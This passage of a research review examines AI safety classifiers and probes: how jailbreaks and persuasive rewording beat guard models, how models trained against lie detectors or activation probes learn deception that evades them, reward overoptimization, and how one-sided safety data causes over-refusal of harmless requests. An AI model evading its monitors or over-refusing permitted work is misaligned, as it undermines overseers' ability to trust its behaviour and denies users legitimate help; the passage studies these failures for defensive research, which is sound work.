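| Test prompts | Correct, Llama Guard 3 | Correct, Latent Guard |
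|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with a string of optimized characters added | 98% to 100% | 91% to 100% |
| Harmful, inside a jailbreak template | 50% to 91% | 54% to 100% |
| Harmful, reworded to persuade | 0% to 18% | 42% to 75% |
| Harmful and plainly worded, but answered | 37% to 59% | 55% to 94% |
| Harmless prompts from XSTest, but refused | 50% to 84% | 79% to 100% |

Llama Guard 3 caught nearly all the attacks that only added a string of characters, fewer that used a template, and very few that reworded the request persuasively. This pattern fits a classifier that depends heavily on wording. Latent Guard did better in most comparisons, but it had an advantage on XSTest because its harmless examples came partly from XSTest prompts that the model had answered. Zhao and colleagues note that Latent Guard can fail on prompts unlike its examples.

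Selecting prompts that a language model got wrong makes the test unusually hard. On the full XSTest, Ferrao and colleagues report F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.95 for six guard models. The guards' average scores over five benchmarks range from 0.69 for Llama Guard 4 to 0.81 for Nemotron Safety 4B. They make many errors, but these results are much better than those of a probe that misses every harmful prompt in a new dataset.

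Larger training sets don't remove the problem of unfamiliar data. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) trained a text encoder to place prompts with the same label close together, then classified each new prompt by whether it was closer to typical harmful prompts or typical harmless ones. On held-out prompts from WildJailbreak, which includes harmless prompts in the style of jailbreaks, the detector missed 4.7% of the harmful prompts and flagged 4.9% of the harmless ones.

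When Qiu and Li moved their detectors between four datasets without retraining, the average miss rate rose to 26% and the average false-positive rate to 33%. An ordinary classifier on the same encoder missed 17% and wrongly flagged 47%. Some of the increase in the detectors' errors is unavoidable, because one dataset labels whole exchanges by the safety of the answer and another uses ciphers spread over several turns. Llama Guard 3, which Qiu and Li did not adapt to any of the datasets, classified 71% of the WildJailbreak prompts correctly, compared with 95% for their adapted detector.

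*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) concludes that common safety tests and the models that do well on them depend heavily on overtly alarming language.

### Training on written intents

If classifiers rely too much on wording, one remedy is to make them state what the user wants before they decide. AIMS contains 1,275 prompts and 1,724 annotations of them, and each annotation consists of a written intent and a label. Ferrao and colleagues trained classifiers on these annotations in several ways, the simplest of which was to teach the model to write the intent and then the label. This raised the average F1 of Llama 3.1 8B over the five benchmarks from 0.749 to 0.792, and they report that it clearly outperformed training on the label alone.

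The best results came from reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and training favoured those with higher rewards. Each answer contained some reasoning, an intent and a label. In one version the reward depended only on the format and the label. In the other it was a product:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{label}} \times R_{\text{length}} \times R_{\text{intent}}.$$

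Another language model set the last factor by comparing the written intent with the annotator's. Because the factors were multiplied, an answer with the wrong label scored zero, however well it described the intent.

Rewarding faithful descriptions raised the average F1 from 0.818 to 0.836, higher than any guard model or general-purpose model in the comparison, including GPT-5.4 at 0.815. F1 rose from 0.904 to 0.958 on XSTest and from 0.685 to 0.743 on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations, but fell slightly on two of the other three benchmarks. Better descriptions seem to help most with harmless prompts that sound harmful and with prompts from ordinary users.

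The gain of 0.018 is uncertain. The reported confidence intervals appear to reflect the choice of test prompts and not differences between training runs, which can be large. When the researchers trained a classifier ten times by a related method, using different examples of wrong intents each time, the best version reached 0.812 but the average was only 0.795, almost the same as before that training. The model that judged the intents was also imperfect. It agreed with a human expert on 74% of a sample, compared with 80% agreement between two people.

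A classifier can also describe a request's intent correctly and still misjudge the request. In 6 of 71 ToxicChat cases where reinforcement learning corrected a false alarm, the classifier had written nearly the same intent before that training but labelled the prompt harmful. Its label apparently still depended on alarming words in the prompt. When classifiers missed a harmful prompt, it was often because they had accepted its cover story and written that down as the intent. About 30% of the simplest classifier's errors remained after all the other kinds of training. These included errors on requests with both good and bad uses, where the prompt may not contain enough information to tell which use is intended.

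### Does the classifier need matched pairs?

Telling a classifier to look for malicious intent doesn't ensure that it will. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) trained language models to answer a question about each conversation with a single word. A model trained to say whether users wanted help with cyberattacks also flagged chemical harm and misinformation, although the question mentioned only cyberattacks. When asked instead whether the user was French, the model still answered "yes" to harmful conversations. It had learned its rule more from the training examples than from the question. Later training on ordinary instructions largely corrected both errors.

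The classifier's training data must therefore include harmless examples that share the topics, alarming words and sentence forms of the harmful ones. Otherwise, the classifier can learn shortcuts of its own. Replacing the pairs with a classifier mostly moves the need for matching to the classifier's training data.

The evidence for strict one-to-one pairs is weaker. WildJailbreak matches its harmful and harmless prompts only as groups, yet the detector Qiu and Li trained on it had low error rates on both. AIMS isn't paired either, but its prompts are difficult, many were written to deceive, and a small number of them was enough to train a competitive classifier. Close pairs may still improve a classifier more per example, as they did for Kaushik and colleagues' film reviews. No experiment here compares paired with unpaired prompts for training classifiers of harmful prompts.

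Matched examples are at least easier to make for a classifier than for a language model, since they need only a label. In unlearning, the target response is the hardest part of a pair to supply, and a classifier doesn't need one.

How closely the harmless examples must resemble the harmful ones depends on what the classifier is for. In Easley and Farquhar's cybersecurity experiment, the harmless examples were about general computing, so the classifier could succeed by detecting the topic. Detecting the topic may be enough if the goal is to make a model forget a subject. A classifier that decides which security questions to refuse would also need examples of harmless security questions, such as how to detect an intrusion.

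Researchers could test this directly with the data from *False Sense of Security*. They could train one probe on the harmful prompts with Alpaca and another on the same prompts with an equal number of their harmless rewrites, then test both on HarmBench, XSTest and harmful prompts in new sentence forms. The rewrites would first need more variety. Most replace only the harmful thing in a prompt, so a probe trained on them might just learn to recognize dangerous nouns and, as in Joshi and He's analysis, to ignore any purpose that the user states. Teaching a classifier about stated purposes would require some pairs in which the question is the same and only the reason for asking it differs.

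## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy the classifier?

Training a model to lower a classifier's score can lower it without changing what the model does. The classifier's accuracy before training is a poor guide to this risk, because training changes what the classifier judges. A classifier that reads only the instruction avoids the risk, because the user writes the instruction and training can't alter it. For the same reason, such a classifier can't supply a training signal by itself, only a label for how the model should respond. The risk arises with classifiers that read the model's activations, as in classifier-guided LIRA, or its responses, as in Safe RLHF.

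Suppose a representation has two coordinates. The classifier's raw score is the first coordinate, but the model gives a harmful answer whenever the second is positive. In the original model, malign instructions lie at (3, 2) and benign ones at (−3, −2). The classifier labels both groups correctly, so testing it on the original model would not reveal that it uses the wrong coordinate.

The gradient of the score is (1, 0), so training changes only the first coordinate and moves the malign instruction from (3, 2) to (−3, 2). The classifier's probability that the instruction is malign falls from 95% to 5%. The second coordinate is still 2, so the model still gives the harmful answer.

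A classifier with the score $6x_1 + 4x_2$ would be just as accurate before training. Its gradient is (6, 4), and subtracting it from (3, 2) gives (−3, −2), a point where the model behaves well. Two classifiers with the same test results can therefore affect a model very differently when used as training targets.

### Overoptimization of a reward

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people to provide the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the large model's preferences between pairs of responses. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or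 best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. The gold scores, measured relative to the original model, fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

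The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the gold score on the best-of-$n$ curve is 1.6 at $d = 2$, peaks at 2.5 at $d = 5$, then falls to 1.6 at $d = 8$ and 0 at $d = 10$. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" only for the part after the peak, where the true reward falls as the proxy reward rises.

The decline suggests that optimization had found responses that the proxies consistently overrated, since random error in the proxy would not normally cause such a fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise were normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score would on average rise half as much as the proxy score, but it would not fall.

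Larger proxies and more training data led to better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The study concerns the general quality of responses, not safety, and its gold standard was a model. But it shows that a proxy can fail even if the language model's activations never change, since best-of-$n$ sampling does not change the model's parameters.

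### Recovery by a new classifier

The same gap can appear in a model's representations. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a small network to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race. The dataset's race labels were inferred largely from dialect. They used gradient reversal to train the network against a classifier that predicted race from the network's representations. Half the tweets came from each group, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

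After 50 rounds of training, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, and the information about race seemed to be gone. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same design as the adversary on the same tweets. It was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on tweets that the network had not seen in training. When the network was trained without an adversary, a classifier could recover race 64.5% of the time, so adversarial training had removed only some of the information.

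The adversary's score was misleading because the network only had to defeat the current version of the adversary, which was still adjusting to changes in the network. A new classifier trains on a network that no longer changes, so it can learn to use whatever information remains. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that developers should never rely on the adversary's own score. LIRA's schedule should reduce this problem, because the classifier trains to a low error before each change to the model, but a final check with a new classifier is still necessary.

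### The lie-detector study

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave examined when a language model trained with a lie detector becomes honest and when it learns to evade the detector. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful response and a deceptive one. A response counts as deceptive if the background facts contradict it. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and a company executive asks whether anything unusual has happened.

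The detector was a logistic regression probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 5% of the examples. It helped to label the rest. A truthful response had a reward of 1, a lie that the detector caught had −1, and a lie that it missed had 2. The scheme imitates reviewers who prefer a pleasing lie unless something warns them. A standard formula turned the rewards into simulated preferences:

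$$\Pr(\text{truth preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}{e^{R_{\text{truth}}} + e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}.$$

An undetected lie is therefore preferred to the truth 73% of the time. The paper puts this rate at 5% for a detected lie, but the formula gives about 12%.

Cundy and Gleave compared two ways of training on these preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the fixed pairs of responses. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, uses a reward model trained on the pairs. The language model generates several responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

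With GRPO, the share of deceptive responses depended heavily on how many lies the detector caught. The trained model's responses were deceptive 8% of the time when the detector caught 95% of lies, and 93% of the time when it caught 57%. The change was abrupt, with over 85% of responses deceptive once the detection rate dropped below about 75%. With DPO, deception increased more gradually as the detection rate fell, and 15% of responses were deceptive when the detector caught 82% of lies.

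The rewards imply that the GRPO model had learned which lies would pass. If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, the average lie earns

$$-t + 2(1-t) = 2 - 3t,$$

which is less than the reward for the truth whenever $t$ is above one third. At $t = 0.57$ the average lie earns 0.29, so a model that lied without regard to the detector would have done better by telling the truth. Nearly all of the deceptive model's responses scored below the detector's threshold. A lower threshold could still have caught many of them, but with more false alarms.

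DPO gives a model no chance to try out responses and learn which ones succeed. Cundy and Gleave suggest the model mainly learned how often the labels favoured lies. With the 82% detector, the labels favour the lie in about 17% to 23% of pairs, depending on which figure for detected lies is right. The model's 15% is not far below that. DPO therefore seems to have been safer because the model exploited the detector's errors less, not because DPO corrected them.

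The third factor was GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty equals a coefficient $\beta$ times the KL divergence. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as $\beta$ increased. With $\beta$ below 0.05, about 90% of responses were undetected lies. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of them.

The detector always read the original model's activations for each response, so the trained model could evade it only by changing what it wrote. A reward model with access to the exact rewards generally produced more deception, presumably because it reproduced the detector's errors more faithfully. The exact detection rate at which models became deceptive probably won't carry over to other settings, since the study used one dataset, simulated reviewers and models that already had some training in honesty.

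### Training against probes

Training against a probe on the model's activations makes the failure in the two-coordinate example possible. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this with a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed and an early Mistral model that lacked them. The researchers trained probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless responses. The language model then wrote its own responses, and training lowered the probe's scores on the activations from those responses. A KL term preserved the model's behaviour on ordinary instructions.

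For a word-piece with activation $\mathbf{h}$, a single probe's loss was

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 + z(\mathbf{h})\right),$$

where a positive score $z$ means "harmful". The loss is zero once the score is −1 or lower. When the probes stayed fixed, the loss fell to zero, but the responses' average harmfulness on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1 stayed above 0.40. The activations had crossed the probe's boundary and the behaviour had remained. When the researchers updated the probes after each training step, harmfulness fell substantially and general ability stayed close to its original level.

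The models became less harmful without learning to refuse. In the versions selected for further tests, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful prompts. Many responses were disrupted text, particularly from Mistral. One model answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. These responses are harmless and satisfy the probe, which doesn't specify what a good response would be.

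The result also depends on how training uses the score. If the score serves only as a reward, training makes low-scoring responses more likely. If the gradient also passes through the score, training can lower the score of the same response by changing its activations. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found that the original probe stayed largely reliable when the score was only a reward. In their experiments on reward hacking, where a model earns rewards without doing the task properly, the original probe became much less reliable when gradients passed through the score, even if the hacking stopped.

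To reduce harmfulness, Fel and colleagues used a probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The probe's direction was the difference between the average activations of the two groups, like the (6, 4) direction in the example, and its score served as a reward. At the same level of usefulness, this produced less harmful models than continuously updated probes did. The result is consistent with the failure of fixed probes, which read the activations of a changing model. A frozen copy reads only the text of the response, so the model in training can't lower the score by rearranging its own activations. It can still find text that the probe misclassifies, as Cundy and Gleave's GRPO models did.

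Using the score only as a reward reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a small Qwen model's activations shifted in a way that lowered a probe's score, even though the score was used only as a penalty. The shift came after the model had learned to exploit the probe's existing errors.

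Wong and colleagues also found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its success. In a coding task, simulated monitors with random errors worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or greater accuracy. Random errors leave no pattern for training to exploit. Stronger penalties suppressed the unwanted behaviour more but made the model more likely to evade the monitor. A monitor that succeeded in these experiments could still fail against deliberate attacks.

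### Retraining and ensembles

Retraining the classifier helps when gradients pass through its score. In the two-coordinate example, once the malign instruction has moved to (−3, 2), only the second coordinate separates it from the benign one, so a new classifier has to use that coordinate, and training against that classifier would change the behaviour. The probe experiments support this, but retraining doesn't always help. Elazar and Goldberg tried restarting their adversary with new weights at regular intervals and saw no improvement over their other methods.

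A retrained classifier also needs correct labels. In the harmfulness experiments, the probes kept learning from the same labelled responses, with activations from the current model. If the model started to write a new kind of harmful response, those labelled responses would include no example of it. Classifier-guided LIRA has an advantage here, because a malign instruction keeps its label even if the model's representation of it changes.

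A model trained against an ensemble has to satisfy several classifiers at once. Elazar and Goldberg got uneven results with this method. A new classifier recovered race 56.0% of the time after training with one adversarial classifier, 57.4% with two and 54.8% with five. With ten, the network could no longer learn its main task.

The newer probe experiments are more encouraging. MASK tests whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. Continuously updated probes raised Qwen3 14B's MASK score from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with several. On harmfulness, 16 non-linear probes gave better results than one linear probe, although both designs separated the original activations about equally well. Because the two designs differed in both the type and number of probes, the comparison doesn't show which difference improved the results.

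An ensemble of classifiers helps less when their errors overlap. If each of two classifiers misses 10% of harmful cases and their errors are independent, only 1% of those cases get past both. If they miss the same cases, the second catches nothing that the first missed. Classifiers trained on the same examples are likely to share many errors, so varied training data may matter more than the number of classifiers.

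### Staying close to the original model

A KL penalty helped in Cundy and Gleave's experiments because their reference model was mostly honest. It helped less in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where it had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

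The penalty in classifier-guided LIRA differs because the retain loss applies only to benign examples. This loss prevents general damage but doesn't stop a malign instruction from moving to (−3, 2). Extending it to malign instructions would be counterproductive, because the developer wants to change the original model's response to them. The harmfulness experiments also applied this kind of penalty only to ordinary instructions, and the fixed probes still failed.

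### Held-out classifiers

A developer can evaluate the finished model with a classifier that wasn't used in training. The choice of classifier matters because information can survive in a form that some classifiers can't detect. Fel and colleagues describe three ways training can make a probe fail. The information may move to a different direction, disappear from the layer the probe reads, or remain in that layer in a non-linear form.

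For a simple example of the non-linear form, suppose harmful inputs lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and harmless ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), and no straight line separates them. The product of the two coordinates separates them perfectly, since it is 1 for every harmful input and −1 for every harmless one. A linear probe's results would suggest that much of the information was lost, even though all of it remained.

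In most of Fel and colleagues' experiments, a new linear probe could recover the information. This was also true in the harmfulness experiments, where a new probe ranked a harmful response above a harmless one 88% of the time for Mistral and 89% for Llama before training, and between 85% and 90% of the time afterwards.

Whether this recovery is good depends on the aim of the training. For Elazar and Goldberg, it meant that removal had failed. It is useful to a developer who wants the model to recognize and refuse harmful requests, because the model still represents harm and a monitor can still detect it. Classifier-guided LIRA is meant to make the model's later layers represent dangerous questions like ordinary ones, so recovery would be a sign of incomplete training.

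A held-out check on LIRA should also cover more than the single layer that the training classifier reads. When the model writes a response, its earlier layers can take information directly from the instruction's earlier representations, which in principle leaves a route around the classifier. The drop in accuracy on dangerous questions shows that the model did not fully use this route, but checking several layers, at positions in the response as well as the instruction, would show how much information remained.

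### Are pairs safer?

A paired loss is harder to reduce without producing the intended behaviour. LIRA's counterfactual loss compares the model's response to the malign instruction with the original model's response to the benign one. Moving the instruction from (3, 2) to (−3, 2) wouldn't change the response, so it wouldn't reduce this loss. The loss can approach zero only if the model's behaviour on the training examples approaches the target.

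That protection covers only the training examples. A model can match every target response and still comply with a new jailbreak. It can also match them by switching to the target response only at the last moment, and Easley and Farquhar suspect that much ordinary safety training works this way.

One result from the probe experiments is consistent with their suspicion. Removing the directions associated with refusal from the standard Llama 3 8B, which had ordinary safety training, raised its harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76. The same removal changed the scores of models trained with continuously updated probes by between −0.03 and +0.07. The comparison favours the probe-trained models, though, because they already rarely refused and had little refusal behaviour to lose.

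Preference pairs offer weaker protection than LIRA's pairs because they reward a difference between two responses instead of giving the model a complete set of probabilities to match. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that methods such as DPO can also overoptimize, even though they have no separate reward model. Performance, as judged by GPT-4, followed the same form of curve that Gao and colleagues found with reinforcement learning.

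The probe paper compares DPO with training against probes on Mistral, using the same BeaverTails data for both, with a harmful and a harmless response to each prompt. Training against probes gave a better balance of safety and usefulness when data were scarce, and the two methods were about equal with 5,000 pairs. On Llama, DPO resisted an automated text attack best, while training against probes worked better when the attacker supplied the start of the response. These were preference pairs, so the results don't show how classifiers compare with the pairs that LIRA uses.

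### Removed or only inexpressible

Easley and Farquhar caution that LIRA may prevent a model from expressing dangerous knowledge without removing it. This probably applies to their cybersecurity experiment, because training did not change the last 17 of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers. Any knowledge stored there remained, and an input that restored the original representation of a question could make the model give the answer again.

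They regard low multiple-choice accuracy as necessary but not sufficient, because a model that always chose the first option would also score near chance. The error on written answers is a further check, but neither measure shows whether the model still stores the knowledge. A new classifier couldn't show this either, because it would reveal only how the model represents a question.

A better test would be to fine-tune the finished model and see how quickly the answers return. Sondej and colleagues evaluated their unlearning method this way, but Easley and Farquhar report no such result for LIRA. If users can reach a model only through its developer's service, keeping the model from expressing the knowledge may be enough, as long as no prompt restores it. This gives much less protection when the model's parameters are public, because anyone can fine-tune the model.

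## Does a classifier-defined target cause over-refusal?

A classifier-defined target can cause over-refusal, but in the experiments so far the main cause appears to be one-sided training data. A model over-refuses most when every training prompt that looks harmful is harmful and is paired with a refusal. A classifier makes this worse if it labels harmless requests as malign, or if the developer uses it to discard the harmless examples that would have corrected the model.

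### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is malign, and a classifier catches 95% of malign requests and wrongly flags 1% of benign ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 95 of the 100 malign ones and 999 of the 99,900 benign ones, so about 91% of the flagged requests are benign.

More generally, let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are malign, $t$ the share of malign requests that the classifier catches, and $u$ its false-positive rate. The share of flagged requests that are benign is

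$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,u}{(1-\pi)\,u + \pi\, t}.$$

Even if the classifier caught every malign request, 999 of its 1,099 flags would still be wrong. For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

If half of the requests in a curated training set were malign, by contrast, the same classifier would produce 95 correct flags for every wrong one. Base rates matter most when a developer uses a classifier on real conversations, to block malign requests or to collect them as training examples.

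### How training spreads an error

A filter that wrongly flags a request affects one exchange, but training a model to refuse that request also makes it more likely to refuse similar ones, because their gradients overlap. Lu and colleagues found this overlap between harmful and harmless prompts from XSTest.

The amount of over-refusal depends partly on whether the classifier's errors follow a pattern. Suppose a developer trains a model on all 100,000 requests, using refusals as targets for the flagged requests and ordinary answers for the rest. If the 999 wrong flags are spread randomly across the benign requests, each kind of benign request has about 99 answers for every refusal, so training does little to teach the model to refuse that kind. If the wrong flags all fall on a group of 2,000 chemistry questions, about half of that group has refusals as targets, and the model will probably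 learn to refuse many questions about chemistry.

Real classifiers' errors tend to cluster. The probes in *False Sense of Security*, for example, flagged a much larger share of XSTest's safe prompts than of Dolly's ordinary instructions. Even random errors would do harm if the developer trained only on the flagged requests, because 91% of the examples would be refusals of benign requests.

Training on correct refusals can also make a model refuse harmless requests, as the study of refusal triggers found. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, show this with 256 harmful requests built around five words: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". They made five versions of the training data, one for each word. In each version, the responses to requests with that word (about 51 responses) began with a stock refusal, while the other responses only explained why the request was harmful.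 They trained a model on each version and tested it on 50 harmless requests per word.

A model trained without stock refusals answered 88% of the harmless "shoot" requests. The rate fell to 72% when the training data used the stock refusal for harmful "shoot" requests, but stayed between 88% and 90% when it used the refusal for harmful requests with another word. For "kill", the rate fell less, from 82% to 76%, a difference of three requests. Every refusal in the training data was correct, but the model still answered fewer harmless requests that shared a word with the harmful ones.

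A classifier's false positives do the most damage when its output is used as a label or a reward, because the model then learns to refuse the benign requests that the classifier flags. In classifier-guided LIRA, the suppression loss applies only to instructions that the developer has labelled malign, so it excludes benign instructions even if the classifier gives them a high score. The training could still affect benign instructions that resemble the malign ones, but Easley and Farquhar did not measure over-refusal in these models.

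### Training on a model's own failures

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, provide the most direct experiment. They used classifiers to choose both the prompts and the target responses for safety training. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes 64 responses to each of 5,000 harmful jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak.
2. Three guard models judge each response, and the majority decides whether it is harmful.
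3. The share of harmful responses becomes the prompt's hardness score. A prompt with 16 harmful responses, for instance, scores 25%.
4. The model trains on the hardest prompts, with one of its own safe responses to each prompt as the target.

The researchers dropped prompts that never produced a harmful response, because there was no failure to correct, and the few that always did, because there was no safe response to imitate. This left 2,388 prompts for Llama 3 8B and 2,488 for Llama 3.2 3B. They trained each model on the hardest half of its prompts. Even this half included some prompts to which the 8B model had given a harmful response only 6 times out of 64.

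For comparison, they trained other models on a random half of the same prompts, or on an equal number of plain harmless prompts. They also alternated each harmful prompt with a harmless one written in the style of a jailbreak, using an answer from the original model as the harmless prompt's target. The table shows the results on WildJailbreak's test prompts and on plain harmless prompts from WildGuardMix, another dataset.

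| Model and training data | Attack success | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 8B** | | | |
| No further training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Plain harmless prompts | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half, alternating with harmless | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
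| Random half, alternating with harmless | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | | | |
| No further training | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Plain harmless prompts | 11.8% | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| Hardest half | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Random half | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
| Hardest half, alternating with harmless | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| Random half, alternating with harmless | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

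Training on harmful prompts alone stopped most of the attacks but also made the models refuse harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. Across both models and two sets of these prompts, the second from WildGuardMix, refusal rates rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. Over-refusal also spread to plain harmless prompts, which look nothing like the training data.

Alternating the harmful prompts with harmless ones reduced the refusal rate on jailbreak-style prompts to 30–51% on the larger model and 52–72% on the smaller one. Attack success on WildJailbreak rose by 2 to 6 percentage points.

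Gupta and colleagues call the mixed models' tradeoffs "strictly better", but this is too strong, because attacks on those models succeeded more often. Some of the mixed results were also worse than the original model's. On WildGuardMix, training the 8B model on the random half with harmless prompts raised both the attack success rate, from 3.2% to 4.4%, and the refusal rate on harmless jailbreak-style prompts, from 20.2% to 39.8%.

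### The classifier or the data?

One-sided data, with harmful prompts but no harmless ones, explains a large part of the over-refusal. Adding harmless prompts cut refusals of jailbreak-style requests by 22 to 49 points, even though the harmful examples, their target responses and the judges stayed the same. WildJailbreak's own experiments had already produced over-refusal from one-sided data without scoring the model's responses for hardness.

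The guard models also had little chance to mislabel a harmless request, because they judged only the responses, and WildJailbreak's labels determined which prompts were harmful. Their errors could still have contributed to over-refusal if they misclassified cautious but helpful responses as harmful, since a larger share of the remaining targets would then have been flat refusals. Gupta and colleagues did not isolate this effect, as they might have by having people relabel a sample of the responses.

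Selecting prompts by their scores had a clearer effect. In the mixed training, choosing the hardest half instead of a random half lowered attack success on WildJailbreak by about 3 points but raised refusals of harmless jailbreak-style prompts by 11 to 19 points. A developer can therefore increase over-refusal just by using a classifier to pick the hardest harmful examples. This doesn't show that the scores were wrong, since prompts that are truly harder might have the same effect.

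Mixing in harmless prompts left some over-refusal, although not in every test. The 8B model trained on the random half mixed with harmless prompts refused 30.0% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, up from 22.4% for the original model. A model trained on the same amount of plain harmless data refused 30.5%, so fine-tuning of any kind might account for the increase. The corresponding 3B models refused 52.4% and 15.2%, a gap that fine-tuning in general can't explain. The smaller model may have been worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, or it may have needed more harmless examples.

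A fuller test would vary the source of the labels and the balance of the data separately. Researchers would train models on both one-sided and balanced data, using labels from guard models in one set of runs and from people in another. If over-refusal changed much more with the balance than with the source of the labels, they could be confident that one-sided data was the main cause.

### Remedies in the training data

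Three other studies reduced over-refusal by changing the training data. In *EVOREFUSE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) generated harmless prompts that models tend to refuse and trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer them. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) added several kinds of harmless prompts to the data used to train Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation. Kim and Kim kept the prompts the same and removed the stock refusal from the target responses.

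The table compares safety training with and without each remedy. For Gupta and colleagues, it repeats the results for the 8B model trained on the hardest half.

| Remedy | Harmless test prompts | Refused without remedy | Refused with remedy | Change on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating harmless jailbreak-style prompts (Gupta and colleagues) | WildJailbreak | 83.8% | 49.0% | Attack success rose from 2.1% to 5.1% |
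| Generated prompts, fine-tuning (Wu and colleagues) | XSTest | 47% | 6% | Jailbreaks refused fell from 81% to 74% |
| Generated prompts, preference training (Wu and colleagues) | XSTest | 47% | 2% | Jailbreaks refused fell from 81% to 66% |
| Harmless halves of political pairs (López-Ávila and colleagues) | Held-out political prompts | 32.9% | 4.2% | Harmful political prompts refused fell from 91.9% to 87.7% |
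| Reasons without a stock refusal, Llama 3.1 8B (Kim and Kim) | XSTest | 61% | 29% | Harmful prompts answered rose from 2% to 6% |

The rows use different models, tests and judges, so they can't establish which remedy is best. Every remedy greatly reduced needless refusals but also somewhat increased compliance with harmful prompts on at least one test.

### Generating prompts that models wrongly refuse

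EvoRefuse starts with an instruction and has GPT-4o rewrite it to add misleading context, alarming words or strong emotion. GPT-4o must also explain why each rewrite is harmless, and a second check by GPT-4o removes any that seem unsafe. The method scores the rest, combines parts of the best ones, and repeats. It looks for harmless prompts such as a request for a recipe for a "dangerous cake" that could "explode with flavour" at a party.

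The score for a prompt $x$ depends on $K$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_K$ from the target model:

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\log \hat{p}(\text{refusal} \mid y_k) + \frac{\lambda}{T_k}\log p_\theta(y_k \mid x)\right].$$

The first term comes from a classifier that estimates whether the response is a refusal. The second measures how confidently the model wrote the response. $T_k$ is the response's length, and $\lambda$ is a weight. A high score means the model confidently refuses a prompt that GPT-4o considers harmless. A classifier's score therefore guides the search, but here it helps find harmless training examples that a one-sided dataset lacks.

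Wu and colleagues added 3,000 such prompts to a safety dataset. Llama 3.1 8B refused 11% of XSTest's safe prompts before this training, 47% after training on the safety data alone, and 6% after training on the safety data with the generated prompts added. Adding prompts from OR-Bench instead brought the rate down to 10%, so most of the benefit came from including harmless prompts that look harmful, and the evolutionary search lowered the rate by a few more points.

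Preference training, in which the model learns to prefer a helpful answer to a refusal, reduced the refusal rate further, to 2%. These rates are based on detecting stock refusal phrases. When GPT judged the responses instead, the rate after preference training was 5%, so the model seems to have sometimes refused without using those phrases.

According to the abstract, fine-tuning on these prompts does not compromise safety. This is true compared with the original model, which refused 53% of the prompts in one set of jailbreaks, while the fine-tuned model refused 74%. But training on the safety data alone raised the refusal rate to 81%, so adding the harmless prompts reduced the safety gain.

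Generated prompts may also be mislabeled. Three annotators rated about 93% of the method's separate test prompts as safe, 5% as debatable and 2% as unsafe. If the 3,000 training prompts have the same proportions, about 60 of them train the model to answer requests it should refuse.

### Boundary prompts and FakeHarm

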